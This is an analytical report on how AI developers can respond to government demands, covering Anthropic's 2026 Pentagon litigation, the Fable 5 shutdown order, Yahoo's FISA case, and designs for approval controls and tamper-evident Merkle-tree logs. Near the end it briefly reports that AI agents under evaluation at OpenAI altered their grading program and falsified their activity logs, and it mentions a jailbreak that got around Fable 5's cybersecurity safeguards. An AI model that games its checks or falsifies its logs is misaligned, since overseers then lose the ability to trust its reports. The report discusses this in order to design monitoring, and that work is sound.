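Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One, in California, challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about sabotage of military computer systems. The other went to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that hears challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its brief there, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the full determination under the 2018 act until March 19, ten days after it sued.

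### Two courts, two answers

Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the hearing it was due before the penalty took effect. She also found that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act.

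Lin based part of the ruling on steps that officials had skipped. The statute requires the secretary to determine in writing that nothing less drastic would work, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth had asserted it without discussing any alternatives. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The stated reasons also changed during the case. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only of risks from future updates. Lin concluded that the reasons appeared to be a pretext.

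Her ruling barred the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic a saboteur and banning Pentagon contractors from trading with the company. The ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon did not have to accept the two restrictions, and it could still choose another AI supplier and end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", including what urgency justifies a shortened procedure. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they refused after weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war.

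On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. The majority also found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential, not because of its political speech, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the statute's definition (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

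The two rulings concern different statutes, so both could stand. ABC News reported on the day of the Washington decision that Lin's ruling remained in effect. The government had appealed her March injunction, but MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court for California put that case on hold in April to wait for the Washington decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 act.

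### What the paperwork achieved, and what the refusal achieved

The formal order was narrower than the informal demand. Hegseth's post barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The signed letter under § 3252 excluded the company only from procurements involving national security systems. When Anthropic challenged the wider ban, government lawyers didn't try to defend it. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, and conceded that no statute supported the ban.

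The government never issued the Defense Production Act order. Officials may have doubted that it would survive in court, because the act's scope is unsettled, or they may have preferred to punish the company. The case is therefore weak evidence that the filter works.

The formal order also gave the California court written reasons to examine. The statute required Michael to provide them, and Lin could compare them with the timing, his friendly email and two years of good relations. A threat made only in a meeting would have left far less to compare. The Washington judges also had a formal record, but they deferred to it. Such a record can expose a weak justification only if the judge is willing to look closely.

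Officials can sometimes avoid judicial review altogether by using a formal power. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit disclosure of a designation and provides that, if it does, no federal court can review its actions. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, which may cover only the decision to withhold information. The government filed its whole record publicly in the California case, but it might disclose less in a future one.

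By refusing publicly, before any formal order existed, the company avoided signing away the two restrictions. The refusal also gave Anthropic its strongest claim in California. Lin found no mention of supply chain risk in the record until the disagreement became public, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's statement. A company that had refused privately would have had no such speech to defend, but if Lin is right about the motive, it might not have been penalized this way. If the D.C. Circuit's majority is right, a private refusal would have led to the same penalties.

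After Anthropic refused, more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Few firms could take that risk to protect two contract clauses.

Nothing in the record suggests that multi-person authorization played any part. Amodei refused on the company's behalf, and a chief executive with other views could have quickly signed the new clause. The dispute therefore provides no evidence about multi-person authorization, though it is good evidence about formal process and public refusal.

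Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. The Pentagon cited this offer of flexibility as an attempt to seize a veto over the military. Approval procedures should settle what a customer may do before an operation begins, so that nobody has to call someone for approval during it.

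The other warning comes from a question an Anthropic executive casually asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the concern was about reliability, law or morals, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Officials still cited the question as a sign of hostility. A single intake point should handle, in writing, both demands from the government and its contractors and the company's questions to them, so that a judge can later see what someone asked and why.

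### When formality helps the government

A company that insists on formal process may get it and then lose in court. The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 act to cover "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, "deny" means only to decline to grant or allow, so a supplier with no hostile motive can be a supply chain risk because it enforces its own terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, has an interest in stressing the danger. The danger is still real, because the Pentagon had only a disputed theory about contract terms before Anthropic sued and now has a published appellate decision that it can cite to every other contractor. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon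 Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

Similarly, the provider that wanted a court order for the NSA's phone records program got one. The surveillance court kept renewing the program for nine years, until a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute had never authorized it. During that time, officials could answer critics by pointing out that judges had approved it. Yahoo's 2008 loss in the surveillance court also gave the government a ruling to use against other companies.

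The main reply is that informal cooperation also sets precedents, but without giving anyone a chance to argue against them. By 2006 the exigent letters had become so routine that phone company employees were drafting them. Because no court had approved the practice, none could reverse it, and it lasted until an inspector general happened to investigate. The surveillance court's 2006 order at least set conditions on when NSA analysts could search the phone records, so in 2009 the government had to admit to the court that it had been breaking them.

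This reply is strongest when the company can contest the order and others can read the ruling. The D.C. Circuit's decision came with a dissent, and the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress can still undo it. The surveillance court heard only the government's side when it approved the phone records program, and the public did not see the order for seven years. A provider that only asks to be compelled may end up with a secret approval that reassures everyone but changes little. It should ask for an order it can challenge, and for permission to disclose at least that the order exists.

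Officials can win a bad precedent against a competitor with weaker facts or less money for lawyers, so a company can't prevent one by staying quiet. It can, however, choose which demands to fight. A narrow, well-documented demand under a settled power makes a poor test case, and complying with it does little harm. A demand that stretches a statute, from officials who have skipped the required steps, makes a better one. The two are much easier to tell apart if the company has made officials put their demands in writing.

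## How much delay the controls buy, and what it is worth

Even a company that chooses its fights well will often have to obey in the end, but it can gain time in which a court might suspend the order, Congress might change the law or the press might find out. Internal controls provide only a little of that time. Checking a document and collecting approvals takes hours, or a few days if keyholders are hard to reach, while a court case can hold off an order for months.

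### How hours can become months

An internal delay is useful mainly because it gives lawyers time to reach a judge before anyone acts. Suppose outside counsel needs ten hours to draft an emergency motion and a judge needs a day to rule on it. The judge can rule in time if the approval rules take two days to satisfy, but not if one engineer can carry out the demand in ten minutes. The lawyers have to start when the demand arrives, while the intake team is still checking it, because the delay doesn't help if the company calls them only after the keyholders have approved.

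How long the company can lawfully wait depends on the order. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, while a rated order under the Defense Production Act usually allows two or three weeks for an answer. Under some other laws, a company can refuse, and the government must ask a court to compel it. The company faces no penalty unless it defies the court. Yahoo gained six months under a law like that.

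### Yahoo's six months

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies, without a warrant for each target, to help monitor people believed to be outside the United States. On November 8, 2007, the government served these orders, called directives, on Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, replied the same day that the company would help only if a court compelled it. He argued that the directives might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. He also noted that the act's protection from liability might expire in February, although a directive could run for a year.

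Yahoo could have challenged the directives itself, and officials expected it to. They then learned that it had no plan to do so, according to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2014), a sworn statement that the Justice Department official signed in May 2008. Yahoo kept refusing to comply, so the government had to bring the case.

| Date | Event | Days since the directives |
|---|---|---|
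| November 8, 2007 | Government serves the directives; Yahoo refuses | 0 |
| November 21 | Government files a motion to compel Yahoo | 13 |
| February 16, 2008 | Most of the Protect America Act expires | 100 |
| April 25 | Surveillance court orders Yahoo to comply | 169 |
| May 9 | Court refuses a stay | 183 |
| May 12 | Yahoo begins to comply | 186 |
| August 22 | Yahoo loses its appeal | 288 |

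The declassified docket, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* (2014), shows what caused the delay. Both sides filed extra briefs over the winter. Judge Reggie Walton asked for sworn technical statements, then for more argument on the Fourth Amendment, and at the end of February for more on the act itself. He needed that last round partly because the government had changed the certifications behind the directives in the middle of the case. In his 98-page opinion, *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* (2014), he called the change inexplicable and the statute "hardly a model of legislative clarity". Yahoo therefore owed much of its delay to a badly drafted law and the government's mistakes, and another company could not count on either.

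Yahoo's internal steps added only two days of delay after a six-month legal fight. In its compliance report, Yahoo (2014) told the court that it had held a call with officials on May 12, the day its lawyer received the order refusing a stay. Officials named some priority accounts and sent a longer list. By May 14, Yahoo had started surveillance on every listed account it could find on its systems.

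Secrecy accounted for some of the 17 days between the court's order and Yahoo's compliance. Zwillinger first read a redacted copy of the opinion at the Justice Department, where officials told him not to take notes on a page about the help Yahoo would have to give. Nobody at Yahoo with the necessary clearance saw the opinion until May 5. The secrecy gave Yahoo a few extra days but made it harder to plan its appeal.

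The directives outlasted the law that authorized them. Congress had written the Protect America Act as a stopgap, extended it once by 15 days, and let most of it lapse on February 16, during the case. Yahoo argued that the court could no longer enforce the directives. But a savings clause kept existing directives in force until their own expiry dates, and Walton read it as preserving his power to enforce them too. He reasoned that otherwise companies that had obeyed would still be bound, while those that had always refused would not. Waiting for a statute to expire may therefore not help a company if the statute has a savings clause.

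In July 2008, Congress passed a replacement law that, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had safeguards the old one lacked. Yahoo's case was secret, so nothing public shows that its resistance helped produce them. The company did not seek further review after it lost its appeal in August.

### The price of holding out

Yahoo told officials on May 6 that it would not start complying until the court had ruled on its request for a stay. Three days later, the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt if the court denied the stay and Yahoo still refused to comply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, starting 24 hours after the court denied a stay and doubling every week.

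At the minimum rate, the first week costs $1.75 million. The total after *n* weeks is:

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

Four weeks of defiance would have cost Yahoo about $26 million, and ten weeks about $1.79 billion. By the end of the twelfth week, the total fine would have equaled Yahoo's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, the NZ Herald calculated. The appeal lasted more than 14 weeks after the stay was refused, by which time the total would have passed $28 billion.

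The court never imposed the fine, because Yahoo gave in as soon as it lost. The government later stressed that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo defied a court order, and the dates support this. Yahoo had refused the directives for more than five months and paid only legal fees. A company facing a doubling fine can perhaps hold out for a week or two while it seeks a stay from a higher court, but it can't afford to wait until the appeal is decided.

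### Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order to Anthropic allowed far less time. The episode began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on Thursday, June 11, two days after the model's release. He then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as the officials had suggested.

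An informal demand preceded the formal letter by only hours. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat without describing it. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused and that the administration acted reluctantly.

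The 90-minute deadline passed with the models still running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the government's concern. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), say the letter set the 90-minute deadline, but Axios's timeline attributes it to the phone call.

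Anthropic gained a little over four hours by refusing the informal demand, then shut the models down less than five hours after the letter. It said publicly that it disagreed, but it obeyed. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but keeping the models running while a court considered the question would have exposed employees to prosecution.

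The government withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had argued from the first afternoon that other public models could find the same software flaws, and senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but argument alone did not persuade the government, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again.

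The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also committed to giving officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to its most capable new models. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The new classifier gave officials a technical reason to lift the restrictions, but the concessions probably mattered too, since Anthropic's own tests had found that the original technique revealed nothing dangerous.

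When a government orders a company to stop a service, the company loses out while the dispute continues. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 while it negotiated, although its older models stayed available. In Yahoo's case, the government went without the surveillance it wanted during the litigation. The Anthropic episode therefore shows how fast a company will comply with a stop order. It can't show whether approval rules would slow an order to misuse a model, because nobody asked the keyholders to release weights or remove a safeguard.

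Congress took up the matter only after the models were back. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision rested on a phone call and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks. Democrats complained that policy was being made through private letters to single companies, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

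On August 3, five Democratic U.S. senators sent officials the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), asking what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model and how a company could challenge a restriction. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Their questions came more than a month too late to affect this order, though they may affect the next one.

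### Apple and the FBI

A delay can also end because officials no longer need the company. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected before doing any work, as the order allowed. It estimated that building the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

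On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement. A week later it withdrew because it had opened the phone with a tool bought from another company. A similar case in New York ended that April when someone gave investigators the passcode. The National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) notes that no court ever settled whether the government could make Apple weaken its own product.

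The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an outside vendor had been most of the way to unlocking the phone when the FBI went to court, and that poor communication inside the bureau had delayed the search for a way in. Apple's six weeks of resistance gave the FBI time and a strong reason to look harder. Apple avoided creating a tool that officials could have asked it to use again, but the phone's contents were no safer, and Apple did not learn how the vendor had broken in.

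An AI developer's refusal may send officials to a competitor or an openly available model. That is a good result if the developer mainly wants to protect its weights or avoid building something dangerous. If it wants to prevent a particular use of AI, refusing delays that use only until officials find a substitute.

### Putting a number on delay

A simple model helps to compare a delay of hours with one of months. Let λ be the monthly rate at which some outside event stops the order: a court ruling, a new law, an election or a disclosure that forces officials to retreat. If that rate is constant and the delay lasts *T* months, the chance that such an event comes in time is:

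1 − e^(−λT)

The table gives the result for three illustrative rates. Nobody has measured the real rate. The longest delay, 5.6 months, is the time from the government's motion against Yahoo to the refusal of a stay.

| Delay | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Two days | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 18 days | 1.2% | 5.7% | 16% |
| 5.6 months | 11% | 43% | 81% |

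At a rate of 0.10, or roughly a one-in-ten chance each month, Yahoo's delay gives a 43% chance of rescue and six hours gives less than 0.1%. If lawyers could use those six hours to file a motion with a one-in-five chance of winning a 5.6-month stay, the chance of rescue would be about 0.2 × 43%, or 9%, roughly a hundred times what it is if everyone simply waits.

The same arithmetic shows why Yahoo was right to stop when it did. Each further week of defiance would have added about a 2% chance of rescue, while the cost would have risen from $1.75 million for the first week to $896 million for the tenth.

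The constant rate is the weakest assumption. Courts close for the weekend, and elections come on known dates. A judge who receives an emergency motion may rule within days, so the chance of rescue is highest soon after filing. A designer who knows the date of a hearing or a statute's expiry should plan around it instead of relying on an average. Secrecy lowers the rate because voters and reporters can't react to an order they don't know about. An event counts only if it stops the order, which the expiry of the Protect America Act did not do.

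Officials may also find another route first, as the FBI did. If they do so at a rate of 0.20 a month and λ is 0.10, the chance that a court or other check intervenes first during a 5.6-month delay falls from 43% to about 27%.

### Handing over weights and providing a service

The formula fits a one-time handover of weights best, because only events before the transfer count. With a continuing service, a later ruling can still stop whatever has not yet happened. Yahoo told the court that its surveillance would continue until the directives expired or the government or a court told it to stop. If Yahoo had won in August, it could have stopped then, but the government would have kept three months of messages.

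Suppose an order runs for a year from the day it arrives, and λ is 0.10 throughout. If the company provides the service at once, a later intervention prevents about 42% of the use on average. If it first delays for 5.6 months, about 77% is prevented, partly because the delay uses up nearly half the year. If the order is to hand over weights, the chance of preventing the transfer is zero if the company obeys at once and 43% if it delays for 5.6 months. Delay helps in both cases, but a company that obeys at once under protest keeps a good part of its protection only when it is providing a service.

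A developer should therefore put its slowest controls on copying weights. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take more than two days to transfer, and pressuring the keyholders would not make the connection faster. The company could still raise the limit or ship a hard drive, so each of those steps should need its own approvals from people who don't run the transfer.

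While a court considers the order, the company can offer officials a reversible arrangement, such as running the model for them on its own servers, or lodging an encrypted copy of the weights with the court and keeping the key until the judge rules. Officials who want to change the model themselves will not be satisfied, but either offer makes it harder for them to argue that a stay would leave the country undefended.

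### When waiting is dangerous

Officials sometimes have a good reason to hurry. If attackers are using a jailbroken model to break into banks, every hour of paperwork helps them. The government made a version of this argument in June. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That is one side's account, and Anthropic says it was never shown a jailbreak that led to real harm. But the objection to delay is sound, because a six-hour delay almost never brings a rescue and could do great damage in a real emergency.

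A company should have a fast path for actions it can reverse. One on-call engineer should be able to pause a model or block a technique once the intake lawyer has called the agency back on a known number. The pause should end automatically after 24 hours unless a written order arrives or the keyholders renew it. Without that limit, a phone call could take a model off the market indefinitely, and officials would have no reason to issue an order that a court could review. Under this rule, Anthropic could have paused Fable on Friday afternoon and spent the next day examining Amazon's report. It might have lost one day instead of 18, although officials might just as easily have sent the letter anyway.

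An emergency can also require a model's help, for instance to find the flaw attackers are exploiting in a power grid. Two on-call keyholders in different offices could approve monitored access for a named task on the company's own servers. The approval should lapse after a day, and the remaining keyholders should review it by then. Copying weights doesn't need a fast approval process. It is hard to think of an emergency in which officials need their own copy within hours, since preparing secure machines to run it would usually take longer.

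Every emergency action should go in the audit log, however urgent it is. The approval software should write the entry before it carries out the action, and should not act if it can't write one. The entry needs the caller's name, the number used to call them back, the emergency as the caller described it, the action taken and the time the action expires. Typing this takes a couple of minutes. If the details are classified, the entry can refer to a document in secure storage. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms switched off logging, and no emergency setting should be able to do that.

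It also helps to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency. Much of the argument on June 12 was over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity. The government doesn't have to accept a company's score, but both sides would at least be arguing about the same four questions.

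Someone outside the on-call team should review every use of the fast path within a few days. Officials who find that the word "emergency" gets quick results will be tempted to use it for ordinary requests, as the FBI did with its exigent letters. If an agency keeps calling without sending the written orders it promised, the company should put that agency's next request through the ordinary procedure unless a senior lawyer confirms that the danger is real.

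## Keeping a record that survives the order

A company that has run out of time must obey a valid order, but it can still keep evidence of what officials demanded and what its own staff did. It may be years before anyone asks for that evidence. The Justice Department's inspector general published his second report on the FBI's exigent letters in 2010, seven years after the bureau began sending them. By then, many of the people involved have changed jobs, and their memories are less reliable than records made at the time.

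### The missing logs in Athens

In 2004 and 2005, someone tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers and the mayor of Athens. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation. The intruders hid software in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and used it to activate wiretapping functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built in for police. Vodafone had not installed the program that operators use to order lawful taps, which keeps its own list of them. Comparing that list with the taps actually running would have exposed the intruders.

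The intruders also changed how the exchanges read commands. Typing six spaces after an ordinary command turned off the activity log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence through routine housekeeping. It kept the exchanges' activity logs for only five days because it needed the storage space for billing data. In July 2005, four months after Ericsson found the software, an upgrade erased the access logs on two of the three servers used to manage the exchanges, and nobody had kept backups. Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' books for the period, which its rules required it to keep for only six months. It had also removed the hidden software within days of learning about it, which warned the intruders before the police could trace them. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked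 at the US embassy, but no court has convicted anyone.

A government that wants a demand forgotten may only need to keep it secret until the company's own deletion schedule removes the evidence.

### What an entry should hold

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a record for every consequential decision at an AI company. Staff would write it before anyone acts on the decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A record of a government demand needs a few more details.

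| What the entry holds | How someone could use it years later |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the demand, or a note of the exact words if it was oral | To compare what officials asked for with what they later admit |
| The legal power cited, the signatory, and the result of the call back to the agency | To judge whether the power covered the action |
| Each keyholder's answer, including refusals | To see who agreed, and whether anyone changed their mind under pressure |
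| Objections and the company's reply to each | To prove that the company protested before it complied |
| The model version, its safeguards and any special instructions | To reproduce what the model would have done |
| The action taken, such as files copied or settings changed | To check whether the company did more than the order required |
| The time of each step | To establish who knew what, and whether a court could have acted first |

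Times are easy to overlook in a record, but Judge Lin relied on them when she tested the Pentagon's stated reasons for penalizing Anthropic. They also show whether an objection came early enough to count. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if staff log a challenge only after the decision, the record shows that someone heard the dissent but not that it could have changed anything.

A model's name isn't enough to identify it, since a developer may change the safeguards without changing the name. The entry should include hashes of the weights and the settings file. An investigator who wants to rerun the model also needs the weights themselves, so the company should keep the old version for as long as it keeps the entry.

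Lawyers' advice belongs in a separate file. In the entry, the company can record its decision and the fact that a lawyer reviewed the demand, without repeating the lawyer's reasoning. Otherwise the company may have to choose between giving up legal privilege and withholding the whole entry. Keyholders may hesitate to sign an entry that a prosecutor could use against them, which is one argument for offering them immunity.

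### How tampering becomes visible

A company that stores its log in an ordinary database can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using hashes, the short fingerprints that also tie an approval to a particular demand. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. The method works only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

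The simplest way to protect the order of the entries is to chain them. The software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500, every hash from the 500th onwards changes. But anyone who controls the entire log can recalculate those hashes in seconds, so the chain protects the log only if somebody outside the company already holds one of the later hashes. Checking a chain also takes a lot of data. To prove that a particular entry is in a chain of a million, the company must supply a hash for every later entry, about 16 megabytes on average.

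A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, giving h₁ to h₈. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h₁ and h₂ produce h₁₂, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

To prove that the log includes entry 3, the company supplies the entry and three other hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The person checking it hashes the entry to get h₃ and then computes:

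h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the root the checker already holds, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it. This is an inclusion proof, and the checker never sees the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

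A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was h₁₂₃₄. The company supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the checker combines the two. If the result is today's root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

These checks work only if the checker has the right root. A dishonest company could keep two logs and show one to a court and the other to its auditors, with a valid proof for each. So the company sends every new root to witnesses, outside parties who keep a copy. Before accepting a root, each witness requires a consistency proof linking it to the last one. The witnesses then compare their roots, and if two hold different roots for the same hour, the company has kept two logs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates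 that identify websites, has used Merkle trees since 2013.

A witness can't read the log from its root. Individual hashes are less secure, because someone could guess the likely wording of a short entry and check each guess against the hash. The software prevents this by adding a long random number to every entry before hashing it. The company should also publish roots at fixed intervals, perhaps hourly, and fill quiet periods with dummy entries. If it published only when something happened, an outsider could infer that a secret demand had arrived. The company can still change the newest entries unnoticed until it publishes the next root.

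### What the log can't prove

A valid proof shows that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not that staff recorded everything or told the truth. An engineer who copies weights over a maintenance connection that bypasses the approval software creates no entry, and the proof is still valid if someone records a false justification.

A second record, kept by different people, can reveal some of these gaps. Network equipment counts the data leaving the servers that hold the weights, so an auditor can look for transfers with no matching approval. Vodafone lacked this kind of comparison. Suppose the network recorded 10,000 transfers and 100 of them have no matching approval. An auditor who checks 300 transfers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only five transfers lack approval, the chance falls to about 14%. Random checks are therefore much better at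 catching widespread carelessness than a single secret favor. For the rarest and most serious actions, such as copying a full set of weights, the auditor should check every case.

AI agents need an additional rule that a separate monitoring system writes their log entries and the agents have no access to that system. An agent with access to its own log may rewrite it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs.

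### Switching the log off

An official who wants no record can order the company to stop keeping one. The best technical defense is software that blocks an action until its approval has been logged. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, describes a working example in which AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer's account permits the required data sharing. A developer could protect its model weights in the same way, with software that releases an access credential only after receiving an inclusion proof, which is cryptographic evidence that the approval is in the log.

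If work depends on the log, a broken log stops legitimate work, so the company needs a backup log server. An order can also require engineers to remove the dependency. That change should require several approvals and create a log entry, so that the log ends with a record of the decision to turn it off. A routine entry every minute would make the gap obvious. These measures don't cover a copy of the weights that the government runs on its own machines.

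### Thirty days

Short retention is a more common problem. Business customers often ask for zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The research group Forethought notes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that government contracts often require it, and gives this as one reason companies are badly placed to police official use.

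When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as a jailbreak that tries hundreds of versions of one prompt, become visible only across many requests. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires retention. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, which records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change.

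CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many customers objected and that the requirement lasted less than three months in its original form. By then, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a default retention period of 30 days for the company's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions to zero retention for flagged content and legal holds.

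Keeping records for thirty days may be enough to catch a hacker, but it is much too short for investigating a government. Lin first ruled for Anthropic 23 days after Hegseth signed the supply chain designation, and gave her final decision after almost six months. Ordinary conversations from the week of the designation would still have existed at her first ruling but would have been deleted before her final one.

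A developer can solve part of this problem by keeping the record of decisions much longer than the conversations. A million entries of 10 kilobytes each take up only 10 gigabytes, so the company could easily keep them for 20 years. It should also suspend deletion for any account affected by a disputed order. This is a bigger problem for privacy than for storage, because the account may contain information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

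Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement for the 30-day rule. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send any warnings straight to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. This works well for a bank worried about stolen passwords, but a government agency using it would hold the only record of its own conduct and receive the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic consulted public-sector customers about the design, though it doesn't name them.

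The developer could reduce this risk by keeping a hash of each day's conversations when it deletes them. If a court later ordered the agency to produce the conversations, anyone could use the hash to check whether they were complete and unchanged. If the agency had destroyed them, the hash would at least prove that they had existed.

Only the law can make the agency keep the conversations. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records, which US agencies may destroy only on schedules that the National Archives approves. Forethought also wants software to send suspicious cases automatically to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the surveillance court, so that the agency is not the only one to see the warnings. It accepts that some of its proposals may slow the government's adoption of AI.

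A legal duty to keep records doesn't guarantee that officials will keep them. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations of terrorism suspects, and a special prosecutor later decided not to charge anyone over it. The public learned the number of tapes because the government had to disclose it in a lawsuit.

### Deletion and classified custody

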